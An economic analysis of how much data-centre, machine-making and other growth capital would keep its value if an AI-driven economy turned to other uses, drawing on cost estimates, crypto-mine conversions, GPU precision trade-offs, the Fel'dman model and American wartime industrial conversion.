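Most of these recovery rates are for assets sold one at a time. A working business is usually worth more than its separate parts, because it also has trained staff, established routines and regular customers. The separate assets of the median bankrupt company in Kermani and Ma's sample were worth 51% as much as the whole business. Kermani and Ma estimate that the figure is 33% for the median American public company.

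A business can change its purpose without being broken up. A car factory that switches to ambulances would probably have to replace some tools but could keep its workforce and most of its suppliers, so it should lose less value than it would in a liquidation. But if nobody wants a company's product and it can't make anything else, its owners can only sell or reuse the parts, and the low recovery rates are a reasonable guide to what they would get back.

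The share of all capital that survives therefore also depends on how much of it has to change use. If that portion is x, and a fraction r of its value survives, the surviving share of the total is

1 − x(1 − r)

With r at 35%, about 80% of the total value survives if three tenths of the capital has to change use, and 48% if eight tenths does. The earlier calculations applied the 35% to all capital, so they described the extreme case in which none of it could stay in its original use.

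## How specific today's AI infrastructure is

The campuses where companies train and run the largest AI models are too new to have a record of resale prices like the one from the aerospace plants. Chip specifications, construction costs and the conversion of cryptocurrency mines give some idea of what the campuses' parts would be worth in other uses.

### What the money buys

A data centre campus costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, according to the *Methodology* of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks data centres through satellite images and permits. Servers and networks account for $26 billion of that, and buildings, land and utility works for the other $12 billion. The investment research firm Bernstein estimated a total of $35 billion in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), while the chip company Nvidia has spoken of $50–60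 billion. The server maker Foxconn expects campuses with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips to cost up to $47 billion per gigawatt, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

Computing equipment makes up 58% of the cost in Bernstein's estimate, 68% in Epoch AI's and about 69% in Foxconn's. Bernstein's breakdown is the most detailed. The table's second and last rows show what remains after subtracting the parts Bernstein lists separately, and the two right-hand columns are judgements about what each part could do.

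| Part | Cost out of $100 | Other uses | What conversion needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips (graphics processors, or GPUs) | 39 | Scientific computing, graphics, other AI services | New software |
| Other server parts, such as ordinary processors and storage | 6 | Almost any computing | Very little |
| Networking | 13 | Other large groups of computers | New cabling and settings |
| Generators and turbines | 6 | Supplying factories or the grid | Fuel, permits and a connection |
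| Transformers | 5 | Any large user of electricity | Matching voltages, and transport if they move |
| Backup power supplies | 4 | Hospitals, factories | Reinstallation |
| Cooling | 4 | Other data centres, some factories | New pipework |
| Buildings, land, other electrical and site work | 23 | Factories, warehouses | Stripping out and rebuilding the interior |

About $29 of the $100 is Nvidia's gross profit, the amount it charges above the cost of making its products. A company that buys GPUs loses that money if it later has no use for them. If a group's AI systems made their own GPUs, the group would lose only the materials, factory time and design work that went into them, so its loss would be smaller than their market price.

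### Power, cooling and buildings

A new owner is likely to find the electricity supply the most useful thing on the site. A large data centre can draw 100 megawatts, and a gigawatt campus ten times that. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, compares 100 megawatts to the power needed by 75,000 homes, or by an electric furnace melting 150 tons of steel. A steelworks could take over the substation where it stands, but the grid would have to carry the power to homes.

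It would be harder to find other users for the power if many campuses closed at the same time. Thirty gigawatts would be about a quarter of Japan's generating capacity and half of France's, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Nearby factories could not use that much for years. Turbines and transformers could move to places that are short of them, as many now are because AI companies have bought so many.

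The building itself is less adaptable. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, a modern data centre can need more than 50 times as much electricity per square foot as an office. Epoch AI's analysts can tell AI data centres from warehouses and factories in satellite photographs by their combination of cooling units, backup generators and substations. Someone who turned a data centre into a warehouse could use the roof and floor but not most of the wiring, and would not pay extra for the cooling and power equipment.

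Even the next generation of AI servers may not fit existing AI data centers. Bernstein's figures imply about 5,900 server racks per gigawatt, or 170 kilowatts each, while Foxconn's imply about 280 kilowatts for each Vera Rubin rack. Bernstein also expects designs that use 800-volt power to need far more electrical equipment inside each rack by 2027. An owner who only wants to replace old AI chips with new ones might therefore have to rebuild part of the power and cooling systems.

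Conversion also has to be quick because the chips lose value fast as better ones appear. Epoch AI calculates the yearly cost of a campus as 24% of the price of its servers and networks plus 13% of the price of the facility, which covers both wear and the return that investors expect. A $38 billion campus that stood idle for a year would waste about $7.8 billion, or a fifth of its original cost. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports that companies have taken between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt, so saving an existing site can still be worthwhile.

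### From mining cryptocurrency to AI

Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, ended mining in September 2022. Until then, miners had earned its currency by performing huge numbers of calculations, mostly on GPUs. Afterwards they could use the GPUs to mine other currencies, sell the GPUs to video gamers, or rent them out for graphics and AI. CoreWeave, now a large AI cloud company, started out as an Ethereum miner.

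Other currencies were a poor substitute, because they were much smaller and many miners turned to them at once. Many of the GPUs also had too little memory for large AI models, and miners had often connected them to their computers by slow links that were good enough for mining. The GPUs therefore kept more of their usefulness than the machines that held them.

Owners of Bitcoin hardware have far less choice. Bitcoin miners repeat a single calculation, SHA-256, on chips that can do nothing else. These chips can mine Bitcoin or the few smaller currencies that use the same calculation, but they can't train an AI model.

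Bitcoin miners can reuse their sites, though. Core Scientific, an American mining company, has been converting several sites into data centres that house AI computers for CoreWeave. It kept the land and the power supply but demolished some of what stood there. Core Scientific's *Form 10-Q/A*, an amended quarterly report, shows that the company had left assets on its books after committing to demolish them. Correcting the error reduced the reported value of its property, plant and equipment by $124.7 million, to $954.1 million, at the end of September 2025.

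Core Scientific had supplied power to about 350 megawatts of CoreWeave's capacity by early 2026 and was due to reach 590 megawatts by early 2027, according to The Energy Mag's *Core Scientific Reports Q4 2025 Net Income of $216 Million*. The write-off comes to about $0.2 million per megawatt if it covers all 590 megawatts, or about $0.4 million if it covers only the first 350. Epoch AI puts the cost of buildings, land and utility works for a new AI campus at $12 million per megawatt.

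The loss from demolition was therefore small compared with the cost of a new AI facility, although the demolished assets may originally have cost much more than their book value. Most of the conversion cost is probably for building new halls with the cooling and backup power that AI servers need. Core Scientific's unfinished construction grew from $112 million to $657 million in the first nine months of 2025, though some of this may have been on sites that had never housed mining machines. Its customer also owed it $343 million for construction that Core Scientific had arranged on the customer's behalf.

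The company's revenue fell while it converted. In the last quarter of 2025, revenue from its own mining was $42.2 million, down from $79.9 million a year earlier, while revenue from hosting other companies' computers rose from $8.5 million to $31.3 million. But by the end of September 2025, customers had committed to pay at least $9.55 billion under 12-year leases that had not yet begun.

Buyers were cautious at first. In July 2025, an analyst told Fortune (2025) that large cloud companies might doubt whether miners could turn their simpler sites into sophisticated AI data centres, and that only CoreWeave was aggressively taking up such capacity. Microsoft and Amazon signed contracts with other miners later that year.

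Cryptocurrency mining and AI use a site in similar ways, since both run computers around the clock on cheap electricity. Core Scientific still had to demolish and rebuild to switch from mining to AI. Its experience suggests that a site's power supply can easily be put to a new use, but that the buildings and machines may not be reusable even when the change is small.

### The loss of double precision

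A GPU can run almost any program, but its speed depends greatly on the kind of numbers the program uses. Double-precision arithmetic stores each number in 64 bits, which gives about 16 significant digits. Many scientific simulations rely on this precision because rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. AI models can work with 8-bit numbers, which have one or two significant digits.

Chip makers have favoured AI. Nvidia's B200 can perform 37 trillion double-precision operations a second and 4,500 trillion 8-bit ones, according to *Improved Scaling for Fast Mode of Ozaki Scheme II* (Kawakami and Takahashi, 2026). The figures for the other chips in the next table come from specifications collected in *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues, 2026), which puts the B200 at 40 trillion double-precision operations a second.

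| Chip | Double-precision operations (trillions per second) |
|---|---|
| AMD MI355X | 78.6 |
| Nvidia B200 | 37–40 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 1.3 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin | 33 |
| AMD MI455X | 5 |

Nvidia cut about 97% of the B200's double-precision speed in the GB300, then restored most of it in Vera Rubin. AMD also cut double-precision speed sharply in the MI455X, but it plans a separate chip for scientific work, the MI430X, in 2027. These chips are putty-clay capital for the buyer, because a company that has already filled a campus with GB300s can only try to make up for the lost speed with software.

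One way to do this is emulation, in which a program builds precise results out of many imprecise calculations. In a version called Ozaki scheme II, the program turns the numbers into integers and works only with the remainders they leave when divided by a set of small numbers. To multiply 12 by 13 this way, one could use the divisors 5, 7 and 9. The remainders of 12 are 2, 5 and 3, and those of 13 are 3, 6 and 4. Multiplying each pair and taking remainders again gives 1, 2 and 3. The only number from 0 to 314 that leaves these remainders is 156, which is 12 times 13.

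For double precision, the scheme needs about 16 divisors when it uses 8-bit integers, so the chip performs 16 fast multiplications instead of one slow one. In theory, this could make a B200 about seven times faster, but preparing the numbers and assembling the results also takes time. Świrydowicz and colleagues measured how fast the chips multiplied square matrices (tables of numbers) of various sizes. They used 8-bit integers on the B200 and an 8-bit floating-point format, which needs 12 divisors, on the GB300.

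| Rows and columns in each matrix | B200, native | B200, emulated | GB300, native | GB300, emulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 27 | 8 | 1.1 | 4.6 |
| 4,096 | 35 | 74 | 1.1 | 31 |
| 32,768 | 36 | 127 | 1.1 | 74 |

The speeds are in trillions of operations per second. With large matrices, emulation lets a GB300 run twice as fast as a B200 working natively. With small ones, the GB300 remains much slower, and the B200 runs faster without emulation.

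Emulation also uses a lot of memory. Multiplying two 40,960-by-40,960 matrices takes about 37.5 gigabytes natively and about 120 gigabytes with emulation. The results can lose accuracy when the numbers in a matrix differ enormously in size. However, emulated results were identical on all three chips that Świrydowicz and colleagues tested, while native results sometimes differed slightly from chip to chip.

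A more serious limit is that most simulations do not consist mainly of multiplying large matrices. Ten of the eleven scientific applications and benchmarks that Świrydowicz and colleagues examined had no dominant double-precision matrix multiplication to speed up. These programs may not be typical of scientific computing, but they range from heat flow to nuclear reactors.

Matsuoka's *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that 8-bit hardware can replace native double precision for a wide class of scientific work because programmers can break the main calculations down into matrix operations. The paper allows for exceptions and sets conditions on accuracy. *Ozaki 2.5* (2026) similarly projects that emulation would be faster than native double precision on the GB300 for all but very small matrices, but its speeds come from a model rather than measurements.

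Świrydowicz and colleagues work for AMD, which hopes to sell a chip with strong native double precision, so they have a reason to stress the limits of emulation. Yet AMD's MI455X does worse than Nvidia's Vera Rubin in their comparison. Agullo, Anzt and colleagues (2026), a large group that includes researchers at Nvidia and Intel, also conclude in *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* that such emulation suits large, dense matrix calculations and is much less attractive for programs that mostly wait for data from memory.

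Agullo and colleagues describe other remedies. A program can represent each number as the sum of two less precise ones. This works for more kinds of calculation, but it allows a narrower range of sizes and gives slightly fewer digits. Scientists can also find an approximate answer with fast arithmetic, then check or refine it with slower, more precise arithmetic. These methods could make many AI chips useful for science, but someone would have to rewrite and test the programs.

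How much slower a simulation runs on a GB300 than on a B200 depends on how much of its time goes to double-precision arithmetic. Suppose a job takes 100 hours on a B200, with 20 spent on double-precision arithmetic and 80 spent waiting for memory. If the GB300's memory is equally fast but its double-precision arithmetic is 30 times slower, the job takes 80 + 20 × 30 = 680 hours, so it runs at about 15% of its B200 speed. If arithmetic accounts for only one of the original 100 hours, the job takes 99 + 30 = 129 hours and runs at 78% of its B200 speed.

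The share of code limited by arithmetic can also grow when the chip changes. Świrydowicz and colleagues measured 131 pieces of scientific code, most of which currently have their speed limited by memory. They estimated that about 50 would become limited by arithmetic on Vera Rubin, and about 100 on the MI455X.

### Trained models and software

The cost of a campus does not include the models that companies train there. A trained model is a file containing billions of numbers. Like other software, it can run in many places at once, although each copy needs computers.

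The model also has to be good at the new job. A general language model may need only new instructions or some further training on examples of the new work, but a model that predicts faults on one chip production line may have learned nothing useful elsewhere. Suppose a company spent $1 billion training a model, and a new one for a different purpose would cost the same. If the old model can learn the new work just as well with $50 million of extra training, reusing it saves the company $950 million, or 95% of the original cost. If it can't learn the work at all, the company can reuse only its software tools, test methods and perhaps some of its data.

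Models trained during a growth phase would probably be strongest at the tasks that growth requires, such as engineering, programming and managing supplies. These skills are useful for many later ends. Judging what a patient needs or what makes a park pleasant might require different training data, which could take a long time to collect. People would also need to check that a model moved to new work still did what they wanted, since behavior that suited rapid growth might be harmful elsewhere.

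Replacing the hardware can also waste some of the software, since a program optimized for one type of chip is useful only while people still use that chip.

### One campus, three later ends

Suppose people build a gigawatt campus to support growth but, soon after it opens, decide they want scientific computing, household goods and services, or a different use of the land instead. To keep the calculation simple, assume everyone changes plans in the same way, so no other AI company wants to buy the chips.

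The costs in the next table are out of a total of 100 and follow Bernstein's breakdown, except for the land cost, which is an assumption. All the percentages and conversion costs are also assumptions. The GPU range for scientific computing comes from the two GB300 examples, on the assumption that a chip's value falls in proportion to its speed. Goods and services have separate columns because their site requirements are very different.

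| Part | Cost | Scientific computing | Household services | Household goods | Other land use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 39 | 15–78% | 60–100% | 0–20% | 0–20% |
| Networking and other computing equipment | 19 | 80–100% | 70–100% | 0–20% | 0–20% |
| Generators, transformers and backup power | 15 | 90–100% | 90–100% | 50–90% | 20–60% |
| Cooling | 4 | 90–100% | 90–100% | 10–40% | 0–20% |
| Buildings and other site work | 22 | 90–100% | 90–100% | 20–50% | 0% |
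| Land | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20–100% |
| Conversion or demolition, out of 100 | – | 1–3 | 0–1 | 2–5 | 1–3 |
| **Total that survives, out of 100** | **100** | **56–90** | **74–100** | **8–37** | **0–21** |

Scientists could use the campus with few changes, since they would need the same power and cooling. Most of the uncertainty is about the GPUs. If the campus had B200s, the result would be near the top of the range, but with GB300s and old simulation programs, it could be near the bottom. Scientists who replaced some simulations with AI models would lose less, because those models can run on chips designed for AI.

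AI models running on the existing computers could provide household services such as tutoring, medical advice and help with planning a home. The lower figure allows for the difference between training models and serving users. A training campus has very fast connections between its chips, and answering millions of separate questions may not require all of them. The figure also assumes that households want that much computing. If they don't, much of the campus would be idle despite being technically well suited to the work.

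Furniture, food and washing machines need factories. A factory could use the campus's power supply, and builders could adapt some of the halls. The chips could do little except help with design and control, which would need only a small part of the campus's computing capacity. If people used half of their campuses for services and turned the other half into factories, between 41% and 68% of the total cost would survive.

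If people wanted houses, farmland or a nature reserve on the site, almost nothing could stay. They might sell the transformers and some of the computers, but they would have to pay to remove the buildings. The land might also be worth less than the builder paid, because data-centre companies pay extra for land near a large power supply.

These last results depend heavily on the assumption that everyone changes plans together. If only one campus closed and other AI companies wanted its chips and other computing equipment, that equipment might keep 70% of its value instead of 0–20%. The total that survived a change of land use would then be 41–50 instead of 0–21.

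At a 70% margin for Nvidia, GPUs that sell for 39 cost about 12 to make. If a group's AI systems made their own GPUs at that cost, the campus would cost the group 73 instead of 100. The lowest result for scientific computing would rise from 56% to 71%, because the GPUs are the part scientists might not be able to use well. The lowest result for household goods would rise only from 8% to 11%. These figures leave out the cost of designing the GPUs, so they somewhat overstate the improvement.

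The trained models would add to what survives, but only if people had enough computers to run them. Suppose the models cost another 20 and kept 90% of their value. For household goods, the surviving share would rise from 8–37% of the campus's cost to 22–46% of the combined cost. In the lower case, the people converting the campus would keep none of its computers, so they would need others to run the models.

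The share of the investment that keeps its value therefore depends more on how far the new purpose is from growth than on any single feature of the campus. If the new purpose still needs a lot of computing, more than half of the investment might keep its value, and often much more. If it mainly needs electricity, between a tenth and a third might. If it needs neither, nearly everything might be lost except the models and some movable equipment.

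As with other growth capital, people who had known their goal from the start would also bear much of this loss. They would avoid only the part they could have planned for, perhaps by building the campus elsewhere or paying a little more for GPUs that could also do scientific work.

All of this evidence is about capital designed by people, and capital designed by AI systems could be more specific or less. Nvidia sells similar GPUs to AI companies, universities and film studios, so it has good commercial reasons to keep them fairly general. AI systems building for a single owner would not need to satisfy so many customers, and might fit every part of a data center campus to one kind of work. But they might also be better than human engineers at designing halls and machines that are easy to convert, if the owner asked for this before construction began.

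## Whether the industries that make machines can change what they make

Even if people cannot convert a gigawatt data centre campus into a furniture factory, they can still build a furniture factory elsewhere. This takes cranes, cement, machine tools and electrical equipment, which all come from the machine-making sector. How soon they can have the factory depends on whether existing firms in that sector can supply furniture factories as readily as data centres, or whether people must first set up new firms to make the machines.

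### A model in which capital cannot move

The Soviet engineer and economist G. A. Fel'dman studied a version of this problem in 1928, when Soviet planners were arguing about how to industrialise. The Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis independently published the same model in 1953, and Evsey Domar explained Fel'dman's work to Western economists in 1957. *Shiftable Versus Non-Shiftable Capital* (Weitzman 1971) describes the model as having two sectors, one that makes machines and one that makes consumer goods. A new machine can go to either sector, but it has to stay in the sector where it is installed. Economists call such capital non-shiftable.

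Let M be the capital that makes machines and F the capital that serves final ends. Each sector's output is proportional to its own capital, as *Simple Equations of the Fel'dman Model* (2019) sets out:

new machines per year = a × M

final output per year = b × F

Here a and b are constants. If planners send a share λ of the new machines to the machine-making sector, and all capital wears out at a rate δ, then

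change in M = λ × a × M − δ × M

change in F = (1 − λ) × a × M − δ × F

In Solow's one-good model, a society can decide to consume more this year and invest less. Planners in Fel'dman's model cannot do this, because machine tools cannot be consumed. The existing stocks of M and F determine how much the economy invests and consumes, and planners can change these amounts only gradually, through λ.

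The best policy has two stages. If the machine-making sector is too small, it gets every new machine until the proportions are right, and then both sectors grow together. If it is too large, every new machine goes to final ends first. Weitzman concentrated on economies with too few machine makers, such as a poor country after a revolution. People at the end of a growth phase would have too many. In 1969, Partha Dasgupta and Harl Ryder each also analysed optimal growth with non-shiftable capital.

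In the model, capital is the only scarce input. Weitzman justified this assumption by pointing to countries with many unemployed workers. The assumption could also suit an economy in which AI systems do the work.

### An economy with 90 machine makers

Suppose that 90 units of capital make machines, 10 serve final ends, and both wear out at a continuous rate of 10% a year. People now decide to send all new machines to final ends, so λ is zero. After t years, the capital serving those ends is

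F = e^(−δt) × (10 + a × 90 × t)

F rises from 10 to about 66 in the first year if each machine-making unit yields 0.7 new units a year, but only to about 20 if each yields 0.13. If all new machines had gone to making more machines, the machine-making sector would have grown at a continuous rate of 60% a year at the higher yield and 3% at the lower.

People could instead convert the old machine makers. If all 90 units switched immediately to final ends and kept 35% of their value, F would be 41.5. Without any conversion, the fast economy reaches that level in just over six months and still has most of its machine makers, while the slow economy takes five years. Converting old machines therefore matters most when growth is slow, provided that the machine makers can build whatever people want.

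If they can build only more of their own kind, this result fails completely. F then falls from 10 to 9 in the first year as its machines wear out, no matter how productive the other 90 units are.

A less extreme possibility is that the old machine makers can't build hospital equipment but can build other machines that do. The new machines accumulate while they work, so the capital serving final ends is

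F = e^(−δt) × (10 + a² × 90 × t²/2)

| Years after the change | Yield 0.7, direct | Yield 0.7, one extra step | Yield 0.13, direct | Yield 0.13, one extra step | Own kind only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 29 | 20 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 | 111 | 80 | 27 | 11 | 8 |
| 5 | 197 | 340 | 42 | 18 | 6 |

The extra step more than halves F in the fast economy's first year. By the fifth year, the step raises F, because people have been adding machine makers instead of letting the sector shrink. The two paths cross after 2/a years, or about 3 years at the higher yield and 15 at the lower.

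A few general-purpose machine makers that can copy themselves would also help. Going from one unit to 90 would take ln(90)/(a − δ) years, which is 7.5 years in the fast economy and 150 in the slow one. A small number of these machines can therefore let a fast-growing economy change what it makes, though several years is a long time for an economy growing that quickly.

### Electricity, freight and other shared inputs

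Weitzman thought that Fel'dman's model exaggerated the rigidity of capital. Machine tools are of little use for baking bread, but a railway can carry flour as easily as building materials. He therefore added a third sector for inputs that both original sectors need, such as fuel, electricity and freight. Capital in this sector changes purpose whenever its output goes to a different customer.

People leaving a growth phase could use this flexibility to save time. They could put all their new machines into hospitals and none into power stations, and run the hospitals on electricity diverted from the machine makers. Some machine makers would then stand idle, so people would get more hospitals at first but fewer new machines later.

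Weitzman worked out when such a transfer is worthwhile in the opposite case, where a country wants more investment. Taking fuel from a bakery frees the fuel but also idles the ovens, so consumers lose more than the fuel is worth. In his example, a country wants to raise its savings rate from 5% to 30%. Even if shared inputs made up half the capital behind its consumer goods, the country would do better to leave them there and build more power stations and railways for the machine makers. This result assumes a common formula for how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. An economy with 90% of its capital in machine-making could be much further from the proportions people want, so a transfer would be more likely to be worthwhile.

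The model still has only one kind of machine maker, whose products suit either sector. Weitzman warned that adding more kinds "opens a Pandora's box of practical difficulties". An economy with several kinds is the case that matters here, and history is a better guide to it than theory.

### American car factories in the Second World War

Before the United States entered the Second World War, people disagreed about how much of its car industry could make weapons. In *Speeches; Aircraft Production*, the union leader Walter Reuther (1940) claimed that the industry used only half of its capacity over the year and could adapt the rest to build aircraft. He proposed making 500 planes a day this way. A press account, *Debate; Reuther Plan*, called that number ridiculous because Detroit lacked some of the essential machine tools and skills. When Ford began making aircraft engines in 1941, its first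 tests showed how hard it was for car makers to work to the narrow tolerances the engines required.

*Arsenal in Transition* (Wanek, 2026), an American army strategist's study of the conversion, reports other estimates of the industry's adaptable capacity, ranging from 15% to 50%. The car companies' estimates were at the low end. For the economy as a whole, the wartime government publication *Conversion* cited a study that found the workers and machines behind $20 billion of the previous year's output could switch to war production. The government's goal for 1942 was $40 billion of war goods.

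The American car industry switched to defence work quickly. In January 1942 the War Production Board, the agency in charge of the industrial effort, ordered companies to stop making passenger cars once they had met that month's quotas. By July, about 95% of the industry was working on defence.

That percentage describes the industry's work, much of which took place in new factories. In October 1941 the car companies planned to do 62% of their defence work in new plants that the government had paid for, and the other 38% in converted ones. A government corporation spent $767 million on plants for car makers. These factories took time to build and equip, so the change took longer than the six months between January and July 1942. Mobilisation had begun in 1940, and war production grew only modestly in the first half of 1942 before rising quickly towards the end of the year.

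The 38% probably also understates how much of the old plant was usable. The companies were selling cars in a recovering market and had little reason to volunteer their factories. Robert Patterson, the undersecretary of war, later testified that the companies had supplied inaccurate figures. A Senate committee found that they became more optimistic about conversion only after the government cut off car production. Wanek notes that there is no direct evidence of deliberate deception.

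How much of a factory was useful depended on how closely the new product resembled the old one. Companies made jeeps and trucks mostly in converted plants. Tanks needed a different layout, many more machine tools and stronger buildings than most car factories had. Aircraft engines looked more familiar but required much more work. Geschelin (1942), in *Conversion for War*, compared an Allison aircraft engine with the engine of a Cadillac:

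| Part | Cadillac engine | Allison aircraft engine |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting rod | 25 operations | 93 operations |
| Crankshaft | 62 operations | 80 operations |
| Cylinder block | 1 piece | 17 pieces |

Geschelin nonetheless described how companies could convert car plants with almost no new machine tools. Wanek's examples suggest this was too hopeful for engine production. Ford had to design 8,128 new machine tools to make engines. Chrysler needed more than 7,000 for its engine plant in Chicago, and by late 1943 it had only about three quarters of them.

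### The tools and the firms that made them

The share of old machine tools that proved usable is harder to establish than the share of factory space. The best evidence comes from *Machine tools and mass production in the armaments boom*, in which the economic historians Ristuccia and Tooze (2013) compared surveys of the tools in American and German metalworking. For the American surveys, the trade magazine *American Machinist* counted more than 100 types of equipment every five years.

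The number of machine tools in American metalworking rose from 896,000 at the start of 1940 to 1,518,000 at the end of 1944. At least 41% of the final stock was therefore new, and more if companies scrapped any older tools. The totals don't show how many of the tools from before 1940 were switched to different products.

The types of tool are more informative. In 1945 the magazine could assign all but 2.6% of machine tools to standard types, although historians have often described American factories as full of specialised machines. So Ford's new tools were probably mostly variants of familiar machines. A standard type can still be quite specialised, and American companies bought both flexible and inflexible ones during the war. They more than doubled their stock of turret lathes, which a skilled worker could set up for a new part and an unskilled worker could then operate. They also more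 than doubled their stock of multiple-spindle automatic lathes, which are designed to make one part in very large numbers.

Output per machine tool also rose by 131% between 1939 and 1944. Ristuccia and Tooze argue that the American expansion was dramatic largely because it followed a long depression, so a fully employed economy might not be able to repeat it.

The car industry used machine tools, so the closest equivalent of the model's machine makers was the machine-tool industry. In 1940, most American machine tools came from about 200 small firms with fewer than 100 employees on average. These firms were slow to expand because they feared bankruptcy if orders stopped. Customers waited six to twelve months for a tool, partly because they often ordered tools only when they needed them. The government eventually bought machine tools in advance and kept a pool for any contractor who ran short.

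Machine-tool makers then increased their output quickly. TIME's *Tooling up for 44-54?* reported that output rose from $450 million in 1940 to $775 million in 1941, and that the industry expected to reach $1.5 billion in 1942. Shipments averaged about $100 million a year from 1929 to 1938, and about $100 million a month between April 1942 and June 1943.

This is the strongest evidence that a machine-making sector can serve new ends, but the toolmakers' customers changed more than their products did. A lathe that could cut steel for a car could often cut steel for a tank, so the toolmakers mainly had to build more lathes. The war shows that machine makers can switch quickly from one metal product to another. People whose new goals required medicines or farmland would need different machines, and most of the 200 firms had no experience making them.

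### Conversion back to civilian work

In July 1944 the War Production Board began to let companies build and test models of civilian products and retool to make them. Military officers objected that it was too early, and after the German offensive that winter the board suspended the effort. The board lifted most of its restrictions soon after Japan surrendered. American metalworking output fell by 25% between 1944 and 1945 as military orders ended.

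Car makers had an easier task returning to cars in 1945 than switching to war production in 1942. They already knew how to make cars, and after more than three years without new ones, they could expect customers to be waiting. Their return to cars is therefore weak evidence that companies can switch to an unfamiliar product.

After the Cold War, defence companies either had no earlier business to return to or had left it long before. According to *Converting the Cold War Economy* (Markusen and Hill, 1992), many had worked for 40 years behind a "wall of separation" from ordinary markets. The government had guaranteed their sales and paid for their research, and their methods of planning, production and marketing had grown steadily less suitable for civilian business. A company could have usable machines and still not know how to price a product or find a buyer. The owners of the three Californian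 aerospace plants whose machines went to auction chose to close the plants rather than give them new products.

Markusen and Hill wanted the government to make conversion plans a condition of military contracts and to create new markets by spending more on transport, housing and the environment. They argued that planning had eased the much larger adjustment after 1945, and that cuts after the Korean and Vietnam wars contributed to recessions because the planning bodies no longer existed. The economist Murray Weidenbaum thought the government should instead use the savings to reduce its deficit, which he expected to lower interest rates and encourage private investment. Markusen and Hill replied that companies would not invest if they expected weak sales, whatever the interest rate.

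Their analysis dates from 1992, before most of the cuts, so it is more useful for its account of the obstacles than as a record of what happened. The lack of a customer might not be an obstacle with AI-built wealth, because people who have decided they want hospitals will be the machine makers' customers. Lack of know-how could still delay the machine makers, though AI systems that learned a new trade in one factory could presumably pass it on to other factories much faster than people can.

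### What AI could speed up

Retooling a factory requires people to design the new product and its tools, program the machines and find suppliers. They also have to make the tools, transport them, and often alter the building. Advanced AI could probably do the design, programming and supplier search very quickly, but it would affect the physical work less directly.

Ford's production of the B-24 bomber gives some idea of the proportions. Wanek reports the hours Ford spent on two sets of design changes:

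| Change | Engineering hours | Retooling hours | Engineering share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 372 changes to the initial design | 48,000 | 290,000 | 14% |
| Later changes to the nose gun turret | 53,456 | 208,271 | 20% |

If AI had done all the engineering instantly, at least 80% of the hours of work would have remained. A modern factory might spend a larger share of its hours on design and programming, since computers now control many of its machines. AI-controlled robots could also do some of the physical retooling.

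Suppose a retooling takes twelve months, with four for design, programming and finding suppliers, and eight for making and installing the equipment. If AI cuts the first stage to a week, the whole job still takes more than eight months, and speeding up that stage further would save at most another week. Getting much below eight months would require more toolmaking capacity, spare equipment in stock or faster construction. Some steps are hard to speed up. Concrete, for example, normally takes about four weeks to reach its design strength.

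Better planning can also keep a factory working while it changes. Ford made B-24s in batches of one design while it prepared the factory for the next. AI systems could plan such overlaps in more detail, and might find idle machines that human managers had overlooked. But finding unused tools would not always have made them available during the war, because some companies kept them in case they needed them later.

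Some economic models of AI include a simpler version of these difficulties. Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (*GATE*, 2025) simulates how investment in AI leads to automation and growth. It imposes adjustment costs on computing capital (including chips, chip factories and data centres) and on other capital. These costs represent the difficulty of expanding production capacity, and users can vary them.

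Economists often assume that adjustment costs rise with the square of the rate of investment:

adjustment cost = (φ/2) × (investment/capital)² × capital

where φ measures how hard it is to adjust. With φ at 1, investing 10% of the capital stock in a year costs an extra 0.5% of the stock, while investing 70% costs an extra 24.5%. If people spread the larger investment evenly over two years, and the stock stayed the same size, the extra cost would fall by half. A formula like this gives planners a reason to change course gradually, which Fel'dman's model does not.

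The friction in GATE depends on how much people invest, not on what they build, so it is a poor guide to how easily machine makers can switch products. Epoch AI also acknowledges that GATE treats demand simply and omits many of the ways one good can replace or complement another. GATE can help show how friction slows the growth of computing capital, but not how long chip-factory suppliers would need to start making hospital equipment.

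Changing what these industries make could take much longer than the change from cars to tanks. An industrial robot arm is a little like a turret lathe, since its owner can fit it for a new job with a new program and gripper, although the conveyors and fixtures around it may need replacing. A lithography machine, which prints circuits on silicon wafers, can print many chip designs but can't make anything except chips.

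An economy that AI systems had built around computing might therefore have a narrower machine-making sector than the United States had in 1940. Suppose three quarters of the fast economy's 90 units of machine-making capital could produce only chips and the equipment for making them, and people's new goals required neither. The other 22.5 units could raise the capital serving final ends from 10 to about 23 in the first year, compared with 66 if all 90 could switch.

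## What it costs to keep capital flexible while growing fast

People who worry that an AI-built economy will become too narrow could ask their AI systems to build adaptable machines from the start. Adaptable machines usually cost more, and in a fast-growing economy the extra money would otherwise go into building more machines.

### Two cost curves

*Flexibility and Competition in U.S. Food Manufacturing Industries* (Weiss, 2001) quotes the economist George Stigler's 1939 example of this trade-off. A plant certain to make X units a week will make them more cheaply than one designed to be "passably efficient from X/2 to 2X units per week".

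On a graph of unit cost against weekly output, the specialised plant's curve is a narrow V with its lowest point at X. The adaptable plant's curve is a shallow bowl with a higher minimum. The curves cross once on each side of X, and beyond those crossings the adaptable plant is cheaper per unit.

Suppose the specialised plant's goods cost $10 each when it makes 100 a week, but $16 each when it makes 50 or 200. For the adaptable plant, the figures are $11 and $12. If a share p of all the goods comes from the unusual weeks, the average costs are

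specialised: 10 + 6p

adaptable: 11 + p

The adaptable plant is cheaper overall if p is more than a fifth.

Weiss used the steepness of such curves to measure flexibility in 299 American manufacturing industries between 1962 and 1989, and found more flexibility in fast-growing industries. In Weiss's model, firms choose less flexibility than is best for society, because they pay for all of it while their customers share the benefit. Fiegenbaum and Karnani (1991) studied more than 3,000 companies and concluded that small firms can raise their profits by accepting higher costs in return for being able to vary their output.

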